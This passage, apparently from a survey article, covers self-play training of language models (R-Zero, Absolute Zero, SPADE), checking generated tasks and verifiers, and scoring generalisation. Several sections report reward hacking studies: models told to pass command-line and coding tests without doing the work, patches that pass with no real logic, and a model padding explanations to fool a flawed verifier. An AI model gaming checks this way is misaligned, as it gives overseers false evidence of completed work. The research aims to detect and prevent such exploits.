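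Training on the vote can help because the vote is right more often than a single answer. On 200 questions from the first round, the untrained model was right 48% of the time and the vote 79% of the time, judged against GPT-4o's answers.

Huang and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero, and a version of R-Zero whose generator received no training. These are the average scores on seven maths benchmarks:

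| Model | No training | R-Zero with an untrained generator | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 42.6 | 45.0 | 46.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 48.6 | 52.1 | 52.7 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 26.6 | 27.5 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion | 36.4 | 37.0 | 36.6 | 38.5 |

The paper's abstract gives the 4-billion-parameter model's gain as 6.5 points, but these scores make it 7.4. R-Zero, which was trained on maths, led on maths, while Absolute Zero was trained only on code puzzles. On broader reasoning tests, Absolute Zero did better with the smaller OctoThinker model, scoring 16.0 against 11.1.

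R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds and then got sharply worse. As the questions became harder, the accuracy of the vote fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. Wrong answers can't fully explain the decline, though. In a separate check that used Google's Gemini as the standard, a 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when 71% of the votes were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% were. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on its own output also loses variety or exaggerates its biases.

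When they used a single model for both roles, it did best after the first round and then declined. Its votes were also less accurate from the start, at 63% against 71% for two separate models. The researchers suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. SPADE also uses a single model, but it determines success with code in the environment instead of a vote.

### How SPADE works

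Absolute Zero and R-Zero generate single questions. SPADE generates whole environments, in which the solver may have to take many steps. One round works like this:

1. In the designer role, the model receives a document from an outside collection and some earlier environments that scored well. It writes a Python program with reset() and step() functions. One document, a physics problem about heating a gas, led to a simulated laboratory with controls for heating, cooling and expansion.
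2. A script tries a few actions in the new environment and rejects it if it crashes.
3. In a separate call, the model reads the program and writes a hint of a few sentences. Its instructions forbid it to give the exact answer.
4. In the solver role, the model plays without seeing the code, 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it.
5. The environment's own code rewards the solver. The designer's reward depends mainly on the difference the hint made and on how often the solver won without it. Both rewards update the same weights.

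Each training step uses 24 games, and the designer replaces them every four steps. The solver trains only on the attempts it makes without the hint.

In one game about audio, the solver had to find the right settings by trial and error. It averaged 0.30 without the hint. The hint narrowed the search to a range that the solver otherwise reached only after repeated failures, and raised the average to 0.65. The gap is

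0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35.

This gap is SPADE's estimate of regret. PAIRED needs a second agent to show what return is possible, whereas SPADE uses the same model with a hint. Like regret, the gap is zero both for games the model has mastered and for impossible ones.

The gap makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The rest depends on the solver's win rate without the hint:

reward = 0.4 × G + 0.6 × W.

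G is the gap divided by 0.15, but never below 0 or above 1. W is 1 for win rates between 0.4 and 0.6 and falls steadily to 0 at win rates of 0.15 and 0.85. The table shows these calculations for two of SPADE's games and two invented ones, using the average return without the hint as the win rate.

| Game | Without hint | With hint | G | W | Designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio settings | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.76 |
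| Probing a fibre | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Mastered game (invented) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guessing a coin toss (invented) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

The fibre game has the largest possible gap but earns less than the audio game. This makes sense, because the solver can't learn from a game while all its attempts without the hint fail. But the coin toss also earns more than the fibre game, even though the solver can't learn anything from it. To prevent this, SPADE instructs the designer to create games in which random guesses succeed less than 1% of the time.

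Rewarding the gap also encourages the designer to move information out of the game and into the hint. Over one run, the share of physics games that stated the relevant formula at the start fell from 25% to 5%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the designer learned to write harder games. It probably did, but the reward would favour leaving out the formula whether or not the solver learned any physics as a result.

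### Results

Liu and colleagues compared SPADE with training on two fixed sets of environments. One was RLVE, a set of 400 environments built by people, whose difficulty adjusts to the learner. The Qwen3 model wrote the other set itself before training began. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks covering competition maths, science, programming and puzzles.

| Qwen3 model | No training | Self-written fixed set | RLVE | SPADE |
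|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8 billion | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30 billion | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

SPADE's lead over RLVE grew from 1.6 points for the smallest model to 5.3 for the largest, partly because RLVE lowered the largest model's scores on both maths competitions. All the methods trained for 400 steps, but SPADE also required writing the games and playing them with hints, so it probably used more computing power.

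More than four-fifths of the largest model's gain came from the four puzzle benchmarks, which most resemble the training games. Its scores on those four rose by 13.2 points on average. Its science score rose by 5.4 points and its programming score by 4.1, while its scores on the two maths competitions rose by only about 1 point each. RLVE beat SPADE on both maths competitions with the two smaller models, and on logic puzzles with the largest.

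For tool use, the designer writes a simulated service with three to five user requests that arrive one at a time. In a banking example, the user asks the agent to check a balance, transfer $1,000, pay an invoice and block a lost card. The solver earns a reward only if it completes every request, and the hint is a plan of the steps.

| Qwen3 model | BFCL v4 multi-turn | τ²-bench | ACEBench-Agent |
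|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 22.0 → 32.3 | 31.0 → 34.8 | 48.4 → 57.3 |
| 8 billion | 35.4 → 41.8 | 26.2 → 29.5 | 60.0 → 69.0 |
| 30 billion | 49.0 → 54.7 | 49.0 → 52.6 | 62.0 → 75.9 |

EnvScaler's 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than SPADE's on both tests they share, with 38.0 on BFCL and 70.6 on ACEBench-Agent. Its 8-billion-parameter model was level on BFCL and 3.5 points ahead on ACEBench-Agent. On τ²-bench, Agent-World's 8-billion-parameter model scored 54.6, higher than SPADE's largest model. The projects started from different models and tested them differently, so small differences mean little. Liu and colleagues didn't train a model on a fixed set of tool-use environments, so these results can't show how much the changing supply of tasks contributed.

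### Which parts of SPADE matter

Liu and colleagues also trained the 30-billion-parameter model on games with parts of SPADE changed or removed:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| A different reward for the designer | 55.9 |
| Games for two skills instead of six | 53.7 |
| No outside documents | 53.5 |
| No memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| A fixed set written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
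| No training | 50.2 |
| No designer training and no memory | 40.5 |

They picked the best checkpoint of each version by its average score on these same benchmarks, so the scores of all the trained versions are probably a little too high.

The alternative scheme rewarded the designer when the solver's return on a game differed from its recent average for that skill. It doesn't need a hint, but if the recent average is 0.5, it gives the same reward for a game the solver always wins as for one it always loses. It still achieved about 70% of SPADE's gain. No version kept the win-rate term and dropped the hint, so the hint's own contribution is unknown. For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the measured gap was below zero for long stretches, so the hints often made play worse. Those models still improved, so much of their improvement must have come from the other parts of SPADE.

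Of the two versions without memory, the one whose designer was updated by training scored 53.2, and the other scored 40.5. Training the designer may not explain the whole gap, because something else could have gone wrong in the 40.5 run. That score is almost ten points worse than with no training at all, even though training on a fixed set written by an equally untrained model had raised the score to 51.4.

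Results from other projects conflict on whether the generator needs training. In R-Zero, training the generator added between 1.5 and 4.9 points. But *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) matched R-Zero's performance with a fixed generator, in less than half the training time. Its generator writes and alters tasks, the solver scores them, and a selection rule determines which ones to keep. In mazes, too, replaying good random levels did about as well as training a generator.

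### Generators that repeat themselves

A model that writes tasks using only its own earlier output tends to repeat itself. Training makes it more likely to write the kinds of task that earned reward, the memory then feeds some of those tasks back to it as examples, and nothing brings in a new subject. When SPADE ran without outside documents, it eventually wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row, changing little more than the layout.

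Liu and colleagues measured this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different items a collection contains. A program turns each environment's text into a vector and compares every pair. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of the resulting table of similarities, scaled so that they add up to 1, the score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The score is 1 for two identical texts, whose eigenvalues are 1 and 0, and 2 for two unrelated texts, whose eigenvalues are both ½. The score divided by the number of environments was 0.68 with outside documents and 0.04 without them, so a sample of 100 environments was about as varied as 68 unrelated ones with the documents and 4 without them.

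Without documents, variety rose for about the first 100 steps and then fell. The solver's best results came at step 111, close to the peak in variety. With documents, variety stayed high for all 400 steps.

Liu and colleagues describe a May 2026 blog post in which Hamish Ivison reported similar findings. A generator without outside material settled on a handful of nearly identical programs. Rewarding it for variety didn't solve the problem, because it found ways to exploit that reward too. Giving it outside documents worked the longest.

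SPICE, an earlier project that shares some of SPADE's authors, also uses documents, but takes the answers from them. The generator reads a document and writes a question that the document answers, which keeps the generator from making up the answer. The solver has to answer without seeing the document. SPADE's documents only suggest a subject, so the model can still get the physics wrong when it turns a sound physics problem into a game.

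Diversity alone doesn't guarantee good results. The SPADE version with no designer training and no memory had a diversity of 0.70, slightly above the full system's, and by far the worst results. The fixed set from GPT-5.5 had a diversity of only 0.12, but the model trained on it beat the untrained model.

Tasks can also differ in wording while requiring the same reasoning, a problem that *R-Diverse* (2026) calls the "Diversity Illusion". R-Zero's penalty compares wording, so it might not detect that a question about a train's speed and one about a filling bath need the same calculation. R-Diverse compares the skills that questions exercise and stores questions from earlier rounds. It keeps improving for more rounds than earlier methods. SPADE's diversity score is also based on text, so it could rate a game about volcanoes and a game about radar as very different even if both only require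 trying values and reading the feedback.

### New knowledge or better use of old knowledge

A model could improve through self-play by learning something new or by becoming more reliable at things it could already do sometimes. Which of these can happen depends a lot on where the answers come from.

R-Zero trains the solver to give whichever answer it already gives most often, with no outside source of correct answers. If the solver gets a question right six times out of ten, training makes the right answer more common. If it gives the right answer three times and the same wrong answer five times, training reinforces the mistake. The method can make the model more consistent, but it can't correct a mistake that is already the model's most common answer.

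Running code can correct such an error. A model might expect Python to round 2.5 to 3, as most people would. Python returns 2 because it rounds halves to the nearest even number. A puzzle that includes this step could teach the model the rule. But Absolute Zero can teach a model only facts about what programs do. Other facts can come from documents, as in SPICE, or from a search engine, which *Dr. Zero* (2026) gives to a model that sets and answers its own research questions.

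One way to test whether training has given a model new abilities is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰). If training raises its success rate to 60%, its single-attempt score rises sixfold, but it could already find the solution before training. Solving problems that the original model misses in hundreds of attempts would be stronger evidence of a new ability.

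Chae and colleagues used pass@k to study Absolute Zero in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*. They write that the mechanisms behind self-play's gains "remain poorly understood". Liu and colleagues cite this paper for the "invisible leash", the idea that the original model's abilities limit how far self-play can go. They accept that this limit applies to SPADE, whose designer can't write an environment more complex than its base model can express.

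There is some evidence that self-play adds to what a model can do. When Huang and colleagues trained a model with R-Zero and then on human-labelled maths problems, it scored 2.35 points higher than with the labelled problems alone, although it had also trained for longer. SPADE's gains in science and programming came from training on games that contained no benchmark questions. But these are improvements in single-attempt scores, which could rise because a model uses its existing knowledge more reliably. That seems the more likely explanation for most of the gains so far, especially as SPADE helped most with puzzles like its own and hardly at all with competition maths.

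*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that improvement lasts only if the process keeps producing information that the model can learn from, and notes that many systems stall or collapse after a few rounds. Systems that start from "zero data" may still take in outside information. *J-Zero* (2026), for example, trains a judge alongside the generator and solver to extend the approach to tasks without a checkable answer, but it relies on an existing set of preference pairs.

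### What SPADE's equilibrium result assumes

Liu and colleagues prove that if SPADE's two roles reach an equilibrium, the solver does as well as possible on every valid environment, without any hints. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The designer writes only valid environments, meaning consistent ones in which code can score an attempt.
- A hint always lifts the solver to the best return that any available policy could get without one.
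- Training could produce a policy that does equally well everywhere without hints.

At an equilibrium, the solver doesn't fall short in any environment. If it did, a hint would improve its return there, and the designer could earn more by writing only that environment. But at an equilibrium the designer can't make such a gain.

The hint assumption doesn't hold in practice, since hints often made the smaller models play worse. Together, the hint and training assumptions already imply that some policy is best in every environment. The theorem proves that any equilibrium must use such a policy, but not that training will find one. It also assumes that the designer and the solver are independent players. In SPADE they share weights, so an update that improves the designer can make the solver worse.

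The designer in the theorem is rewarded only for the gap, but most of the real designer's reward depends on the win rate. Even if the solver played every game perfectly, the real designer could still receive a reward of 0.60 for a coin toss.

The model is trained to do as well as possible according to reward code that it wrote itself. If the code for a simulated bank rewards transfers that skip an identity check, the highest-scoring policy skips the check. In a question about Absolute Zero on the Effective Altruism Forum, alapmi points out that the usual ways of shaping a model's behaviour assume a fixed environment, but in Absolute Zero the task generator is part of the agent.

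## Checking tasks that no person has read

A generated task can go wrong in its instruction, its environment or its verifier. Agent World Model's playlist task, in which the agent has to add a song to a particular playlist, could have any of these faults:

| Fault | In the playlist task | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | The playlist doesn't exist and no tool can create it | Every attempt fails, so the learner learns nothing |
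| Trivial | The song is already in the playlist | Every attempt succeeds, even one that does nothing |
| Mis-stated | The verifier wants the song at the top, but the instruction doesn't mention this | The learner earns reward for a lucky guess |
| The verifier accepts wrong work | It looks for the song in any playlist | Putting the song in the wrong playlist earns a reward |
| The verifier rejects right work | It expects one particular tool, though another does the same job | Training discourages a correct method |

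Impossible and trivial tasks mostly waste computing power, and a difficulty filter like XLand's removes many of them. The other faults are worse because the agent can learn something false from them.

### XLand's zero scores

DeepMind tested its XLand agents on 1,678 combinations of world and game, each with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. The final agent earned no reward on about 5% of them. The researchers examined the games in those tasks and found that a person couldn't have solved them either. Most required the agent to get its opponent onto a particular floor or to make the opponent hold an object, and a player has no reliable way to force either. In one task, a rare physics fault had put the object the agent needed out of its reach.

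DeepMind's program had already discarded games whose goals were always or never true. Goals that required an opponent to stand on a floor or hold an object passed this check because the opponent can do these things, even though the agent can't make it do them.

Checking for scores of zero finds only tasks that give too little reward. In a hand-written task called Stop Rolling, the agent had to keep a ball off the floor at the bottom of a slope without holding it. One agent picked the ball up and let it drop, earning reward while it was in the air. A later agent blocked the ball with its body, as one would hope. Both scored above zero, so one could see the difference only by watching them play.

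### Audits of terminal and coding tasks

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,860 tasks for agents that work at a command line. The researchers asked three leading models to pass each task's tests without doing the work. The models couldn't see the verifier's code. They passed in 4,848 attempts, and a language model judged 75% of those to be cheating. At least one exploit was confirmed in 409 tasks (22%). The researchers checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no mistakes by the judge.

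Most of the audited tasks were generated: 1,376 of the 1,860 came from an early release of the SETA collection. To build the collection, described in *SETA*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model turn material such as Stack Overflow questions into tasks with tests. Zeng and colleagues found exploits in 238 (17%) of the SETA tasks and in 171 (35%) of the other 484.

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same audit, but counts only the 331 tasks confirmed as exploitable in a more thorough second round. On that count, 18% of SETA tasks and 19% of the rest were exploitable. Neither paper's count suggests that the generated tasks were easier to cheat on than the others. The two counts differ most on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a popular human-curated benchmark, with 47 and 14 exploitable tasks out of 89. In about 62% of the cheating attempts that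 Bercovich and colleagues collected, the agent's work passed the tests but contained no real logic.

These figures show what models can do when told to cheat. A learner without that instruction may never find the same exploits, although it gets far more attempts and is rewarded for any it finds.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) used a stricter test on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which is based on real bug reports and fixes. A task counted as hackable only if it accepted a patch that behaved differently from the correct one on the same inputs. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of tasks were hackable. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. Some of those patches may be harmless alternatives. The rates were 8.2% and 21.8% if we count only differences in cases that the bug report describes.

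When Rajan hid the correct patch from the newer attacker, 31% of its supposed exploits were the correct fix. An audit that counts every success by an attacker as cheating, without comparing it with the correct patch, would overstate the problem.

Rajan also examined attempts that developers had used to train an open coding model. The attempts, all of which had passed their tests, came from SWE-smith, a set of tasks with deliberately inserted bugs and descriptions written by a language model. Among 873 attempts whose patch differed from the reference fix, model reviewers judged 60 (6.9%) to be wrong, and other reviews gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%. One wrong fix handled only the exact case in the test. These were ordinary training attempts, so they are better evidence of how often a learner is rewarded for wrong work than a deliberate attack would be.

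Fault rates are much higher in tasks that come straight from a generator. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 500 websites, such as shops and banks, with 6,842 tasks. The sites averaged 12.4 defects each, and only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. After the researchers' system checked and repaired the sites, that rose to 94.8%. About one task in twenty was still impossible, a smaller share than the 11.5% to 14% that model reviewers estimated for Agent World Model.

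### Running the code and testing resets

Li and colleagues list what a generated task needs besides valid state transitions: an agent must be able to carry it out, it must have a solution, and its verifier must give the correct reward. The cheapest checks simply run the code. *FACET* (2026), a method for generating command-line tasks, accepts a task only if all of these are true:

1. The environment builds.
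2. The verifier rejects the starting state.
3. The reference solution runs without failing.
4. The verifier accepts the state that the solution leaves behind.

In the playlist example, a missing playlist would fail at step 3 or 4, and a song that was already there would fail at step 2. A verifier that accepts the song in any playlist would pass all four steps.

A task can be impossible even when the parts of a generated website fit together, because the site may lack, for example, the button that submits an order. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of their system that used only fixed rules, such as whether every link leads somewhere and every page matches the database. This raised the share of feasible tasks only from 48.6% to 53.2%.

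A builder also needs to check that reset() restores the same state every time. GRPO compares several attempts at one task and attributes differences in reward to the agent's choices. If one attempt starts with a song that an earlier attempt added, its reward may differ for reasons unrelated to those choices. A simple test is to reset the environment twice and compare the states, then run the same actions from each and compare again. Environments that are random by design need a fixed seed for this test.

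*BehaviorPilot* (2026) tries to prevent the problem when the environment is written. It instructs the generator not to let tools that change records use the clock or random numbers to create stored values. Otherwise two identical attempts could produce different order numbers, and a verifier that compares records might fail one of them. Rajan allowed for similar variation by running each test input twice on the correct patch and dropping inputs whose results changed.

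### Proving that a task has a solution

For a maze, a search algorithm can prove that a route exists. For most software tasks, the practical proof is a solution that works.

SETA's generator writes a reference solution along with the tests. A task passes SETA's checks only if doing nothing fails every test and the reference solution passes them all. But the same model writes the solution and the tests, so both can depend on an assumption that the instruction never mentions. If that assumption is that new songs go at the top of a playlist, the reference solution will pass, but an agent that adds the song at the bottom will fail.

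Shen and colleagues therefore had another model examine the tasks that every attempt had failed. It read the tests, the instruction and the agents' logs, and decided whether each task was too hard or badly designed. It found design flaws in around 2% of tasks (94), which the researchers removed. This check catches hidden requirements that no agent guesses. But if agents guess a requirement correctly in a fifth of attempts, the model never examines the task, and a difficulty filter would keep it as a useful challenge.

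Checking feasibility also appears to help training. When Zhang and colleagues left out that check, the share of feasible tasks fell from 94.8% to 75.6%, and the learner's success rate on held-out generated websites fell from 58.7% to 38.5%.

### Known wrong answers, and right ones

The builder should also test a verifier on work that is definitely wrong. The easiest case to try is an agent that does nothing, but the builder learns more from a near miss. In the playlist task, that might be adding the right song to the wrong playlist.

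*Veritas* (2026) reports such tests on benchmarks that researchers already use. In τ²-bench, the customer service benchmark that several of the projects above used to measure their gains, 57 of 146 tasks had weak checks. For 33 of them, the verifier rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted a near miss. For the other 24, an agent that did nothing passed the part of the check that compares databases. In another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, 27 of 82 verifiers accepted wrong work or rejected correct work. Small differences in scores on such benchmarks therefore deserve some caution.

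Verifiers can also be tested with correct answers that have been deliberately spoiled. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks and altered them in known ways, for example by scaling the numbers, shuffling rows or cutting the data short. Five of the 40 verifiers accepted at least one clearly wrong output, and one of them passed a table whose key values were missing. An agent told to look for shortcuts had earned no reward on any of the 61 tasks it finished, including four of these five. Spoiled outputs can reveal faults that an agent looking for easy ways to pass may miss, such as tolerances that are too loose and values that the verifier never checks.

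A verifier that rejects everything would look perfect in all these tests, so verifiers must also be tested on correct solutions. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write verifiers for 222 tasks and then ran them on 4,993 hidden test cases. Every model's verifiers were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones. In the records the researchers analysed, most wrongful rejections came from verifiers that accepted no solutions.

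The models often missed these faults when they tested their own work. Some tried only solutions that shared the verifier's mistaken assumption, and others never confirmed that any correct solution would pass. A builder should therefore collect several correct solutions that reach the goal in different ways, preferably from different models or people.

### Repairing a verifier

Tests added to stop a verifier from accepting wrong work can also be wrong. Rajan had a model write tests to block known exploits and then ran each test on the correct patch. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the correct patch. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one required the opposite of what the function's documentation described.

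A language model was a poor judge of whether these repairs worked. It often predicted that a new test would block an exploit. Running the tests settled 61 of these predictions, and only 31 were right. In one version of the experiment, the model classified seven tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

Zeng and colleagues developed a longer process that they call *verifier hardening*. It works like this:

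1. The system moves the verifier to a separate workspace that the agent can't alter, and passes it only the files it needs for scoring.
2. One model reads the verifier and looks for a way to pass without doing the task.
3. If it finds one, another model proposes a repair.
4. The repair takes effect only if a reviewer approves it, earlier honest solutions still pass, and a fresh agent can still solve the task from its instructions.
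5. The search starts again on the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds on Terminal-Bench.

The table shows Claude Opus 5's results on the tasks, as shares of individual attempts. Claude Opus 5 is a stronger model than the one that did the hardening.

| Attempts by Claude Opus 5 | SETA, before | SETA, after | Terminal-Bench, before | Terminal-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts that pass | 95.3% | 90.3% | 93.1% | 91.2% |
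| Cheating attempts that pass, without seeing the verifier | 90.1% | 35.1% | 69.9% | 12.1% |
| Cheating attempts that pass, after reading the verifier | 98.9% | 74.2% | 99.3% | 63.1% |

The 155 SETA tasks were all drawn from those confirmed to be exploitable, so the rates before hardening are much higher than they would be for a random selection. The improvement is large, but an attacker that can read the verifier still usually succeeds. Builders should keep the verifier's code away from the learner, though a learner can also discover some of the verifier's weaknesses through its rewards.

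Step 4 keeps many repairs from blocking correct work. When the researchers skipped it on Terminal-Bench, cheating after reading the verifier succeeded slightly less often (57.5% instead of 63.1%), but honest attempts passed only 71.2% of the time. Replaying old solutions doesn't catch every such mistake. One repaired verifier accepted all 11 stored solutions but would have rejected a new correct one, because it no longer received a file that the new solution needed. The fresh agent's attempt exposed the problem.

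### A second verifier

A second verifier can catch the first one's errors if it makes different ones. Suppose each of two verifiers accepts 10% of wrong attempts and 95% of right ones. If their errors are independent and an attempt has to satisfy both, the pair accepts 1% of wrong attempts and about 90% of right ones. If one model wrote both verifiers and made the same mistake in each, the pair may still accept nearly 10% of wrong attempts.

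*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of judging 450 hand-labelled attempts at smartphone tasks. A language model judging alone agreed with the labels 72% of the time, and only 53% of the attempts it passed were successful. The other method used code to compare each change the agent made with a reference list, and used a model only to judge flexible parts, such as the wording of a message. This method agreed with the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the attempts it passed were successful.

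People wrote the lists of reference actions for Gaia2, so this kind of check may not work as well for fully generated tasks. If a model writes both the task and the reference actions, the comparison will be exact, but the reference actions may be wrong.

In Agent World Model, the judge that combines database checks with the agent's actions can also return the verdict "Environment Error". Wang and colleagues added it because generated services sometimes fail or only partly update their records. A builder could inspect tasks with this verdict first, instead of counting them as failures by the learner.

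### Reading a random sample

Nobody can read millions of tasks, but a person can read a few hundred. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 tasks picked at random and finds no faults. If the true share of faulty tasks is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

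The 95% upper bound on the share of faulty tasks hardly depends on the size of the pool, but the number of faulty tasks it allows grows with the pool. XLand's second version had 25 billion possible task variants, so a bound of 1% would allow up to 250 million faulty ones. A clean sample of 3,000 would lower the bound to about 0.1%, or 25 million tasks.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. If the reviewer misses half of them, the bound doubles to about 2%. The tasks must also be selected at random. Zeng and colleagues' check of 49 tasks would give an upper bound of about 6% on the judge's error rate, but they checked the first 49, which may not have been typical. Faults also cluster because all the tasks in one environment share its bugs, so checking 300 tasks from 300 services reveals more about the generator than checking 300 tasks from 30 services.

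It also matters when the reviewer takes the sample. Say 1% of generated tasks are faulty, and a difficulty filter keeps 40% of the faulty tasks but only 10% of the sound ones. This could happen if most sound tasks are too hard for the learner, while a careless verifier accepts some lucky guesses and so makes its tasks look moderately difficult. Out of all generated tasks, the filter keeps

- 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.4% that are faulty;
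- 0.99 × 0.10 = 9.9% that are sound.

The share of faulty tasks in training is then 0.4 / (0.4 + 9.9), or about 4%. A sample of 300 unfiltered tasks has a 5% chance of containing no faulty ones. For 300 filtered tasks, which would contain about 12 faulty ones on average, that chance is less than 1 in 100,000. Reviewers should therefore read the tasks the learner trains on. But the filter removes impossible tasks, so a sample from the unfiltered pool is better for estimating how many of those the generator makes.

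Having people try the tasks can reveal faults that an automatic measure misses. On Zhang and colleagues' unrepaired websites, people completed 36.9% of the tasks. After the rule-based checks and repairs, the automatically measured share of feasible tasks rose slightly, but people completed only 27.2%. With the full system, people completed 91.4%.

A reviewer should also read some of the attempts that earned a reward. A reviewer can easily miss in the code that a verifier ignores the playlist's name, but is much more likely to notice after seeing an agent rewarded for putting the song in the wrong playlist.

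### Watching the reward during training

A sudden jump in reward is worth investigating. If a learner goes from solving 20% of a group of tasks to 90% within a few training steps, it may have learned a real skill or found a fault in the verifier. Reading attempts from before and after the jump should show which. But two experiments from 2026 suggest that a verifier can reward a lot of wrong work without a sudden jump.

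Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a preregistered experiment, with the main analysis fixed before the data existed. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 short Python problems, which people had written. One copy earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per problem, which let some wrong programs through. The other had to pass a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. Zhang repeated each run with five random seeds.

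The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on held-out problems the model trained with the stronger tests finished only 0.20 points ahead. The 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance for a negligible difference. The harm was small even though nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs that Zhang audited contained real bugs. The rest failed the stronger tests for other reasons.

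The wrong passes began at the first step of training and never became more common, so there was no jump to notice. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, and training seems to have kept them without teaching the model to find more. An audit that takes little compute could have located the problem before training. Zhang took 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. This count correlated strongly (0.80) with where the wrong rewards later appeared. The experiment covered small models, short problems and 400 training steps, so it doesn't show that weak tests are harmless for large agents on long tasks.

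*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a flawed verifier made the learner worse. The learner, a model with 4 billion parameters, had to explain why a security rule allowed or blocked a request. The researchers could compute exactly which features of the request mattered, so they knew the true score of every explanation. They then trained the model with flawed verifiers, one of which checked that an explanation cited enough relevant features but didn't penalise irrelevant ones.

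With that verifier, the model learned to pad its explanations. On held-out cases, the verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 before training to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871. In one explanation from late in training, the model cited eight features when only three mattered. The number of features cited was a better warning than the reward, which made training look successful.

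Another verifier checked only whether the explanation gave the right decision. Its reward reached the maximum almost immediately, and the model then learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. A reward that reaches its maximum early can be a sign that the verifier checks too little.

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested each verifier before training by giving it pairs of explanations with known true scores. The verifier that encouraged padding preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time, and the one that checked only the decision did so 50% of the time, as often as random guessing would. Three measurements together predicted the kind of failure that followed: these error rates, whether the verifier scored explanations too generously, and how often its reward hit the maximum in a short trial run. They didn't reliably predict how severe the failure would be.

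The outcomes probably differed because the exploitable flaws differed. In Zhang's experiment, each weak set of tests accepted different wrong programs, so a mistake that earned reward on one problem was useless on the next. Padding earned reward on every task, so the model could learn it as a general habit. Generated environments may be more prone to flaws shared across tasks, because a generator tends to repeat its mistakes. Reward hacking learned in training can also spread to other behaviour.

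Builders can look for such habits by scoring a sample of attempts with a stricter verifier that is never used to compute the reward. The share of wrongly rewarded programs in Zhang's runs started high and stayed level. In the padding runs, the gap between the reward and the true score grew during training, even though the reward curve looked healthy throughout.

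## Testing whether skills carry over to new tasks

Even with sound tasks and accurate rewards, a high training score shows only that an agent can do the tasks it practised. To find out whether its skills carry over, a builder has to test it on tasks held out of training and then decide how to combine the scores.

### Why an average score misleads

XLand's tasks differ greatly in how much reward they offer. An agent that starts beside the sphere it has to hold can earn nearly 900 points, while one that spends most of the episode rearranging cubes may have time to earn only 50. A plain average therefore mostly reflects performance on high-reward tasks. Dividing each return by the best possible return would put tasks on the same scale, but nobody knows the best possible return for most games.

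Stooke and colleagues therefore divided by an estimate. For each goal, they compared the agent's return against its toughest co-players with the highest return that any mix of their trained agents could get under the same conditions. Here is an invented example with five games:

| Game | Best known return | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a sphere in plain view | 800 | 800 (100%) | 600 (75%) |
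| Keep a pyramid in sight | 600 | 540 (90%) | 360 (60%) |
| Hide from a skilled seeker | 450 | 270 (60%) | 225 (50%) |
| Put a pyramid on an upper floor | 100 | 10 (10%) | 40 (40%) |
| Line up three cubes | 50 | 0 (0%) | 15 (30%) |

A looks much better by average return, with 324 points against 248. Its whole lead comes from the first two games, since the differences in the other three cancel out. The average percentages are almost equal, at 52% and 51%, but they don't show that A failed completely at the last game. Comparing only the worst scores would show that failure, but if a test set contains even one impossible task, every agent's worst score is 0.

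*Normalised percentiles* come from sorting each agent's percentages from lowest to highest. Agent A's are 0, 10, 60, 90 and 100, and agent B's are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 75. The lowest is the 0th percentile, the next is the 25th, and the middle is the 50th, or median. DeepMind counts one agent as better than another only if it scores at least as high at every percentile from 0 to 50 and higher at one or more. Because percentiles above 50 don't count, an agent can't make up for failing most of the games by excelling at the others.

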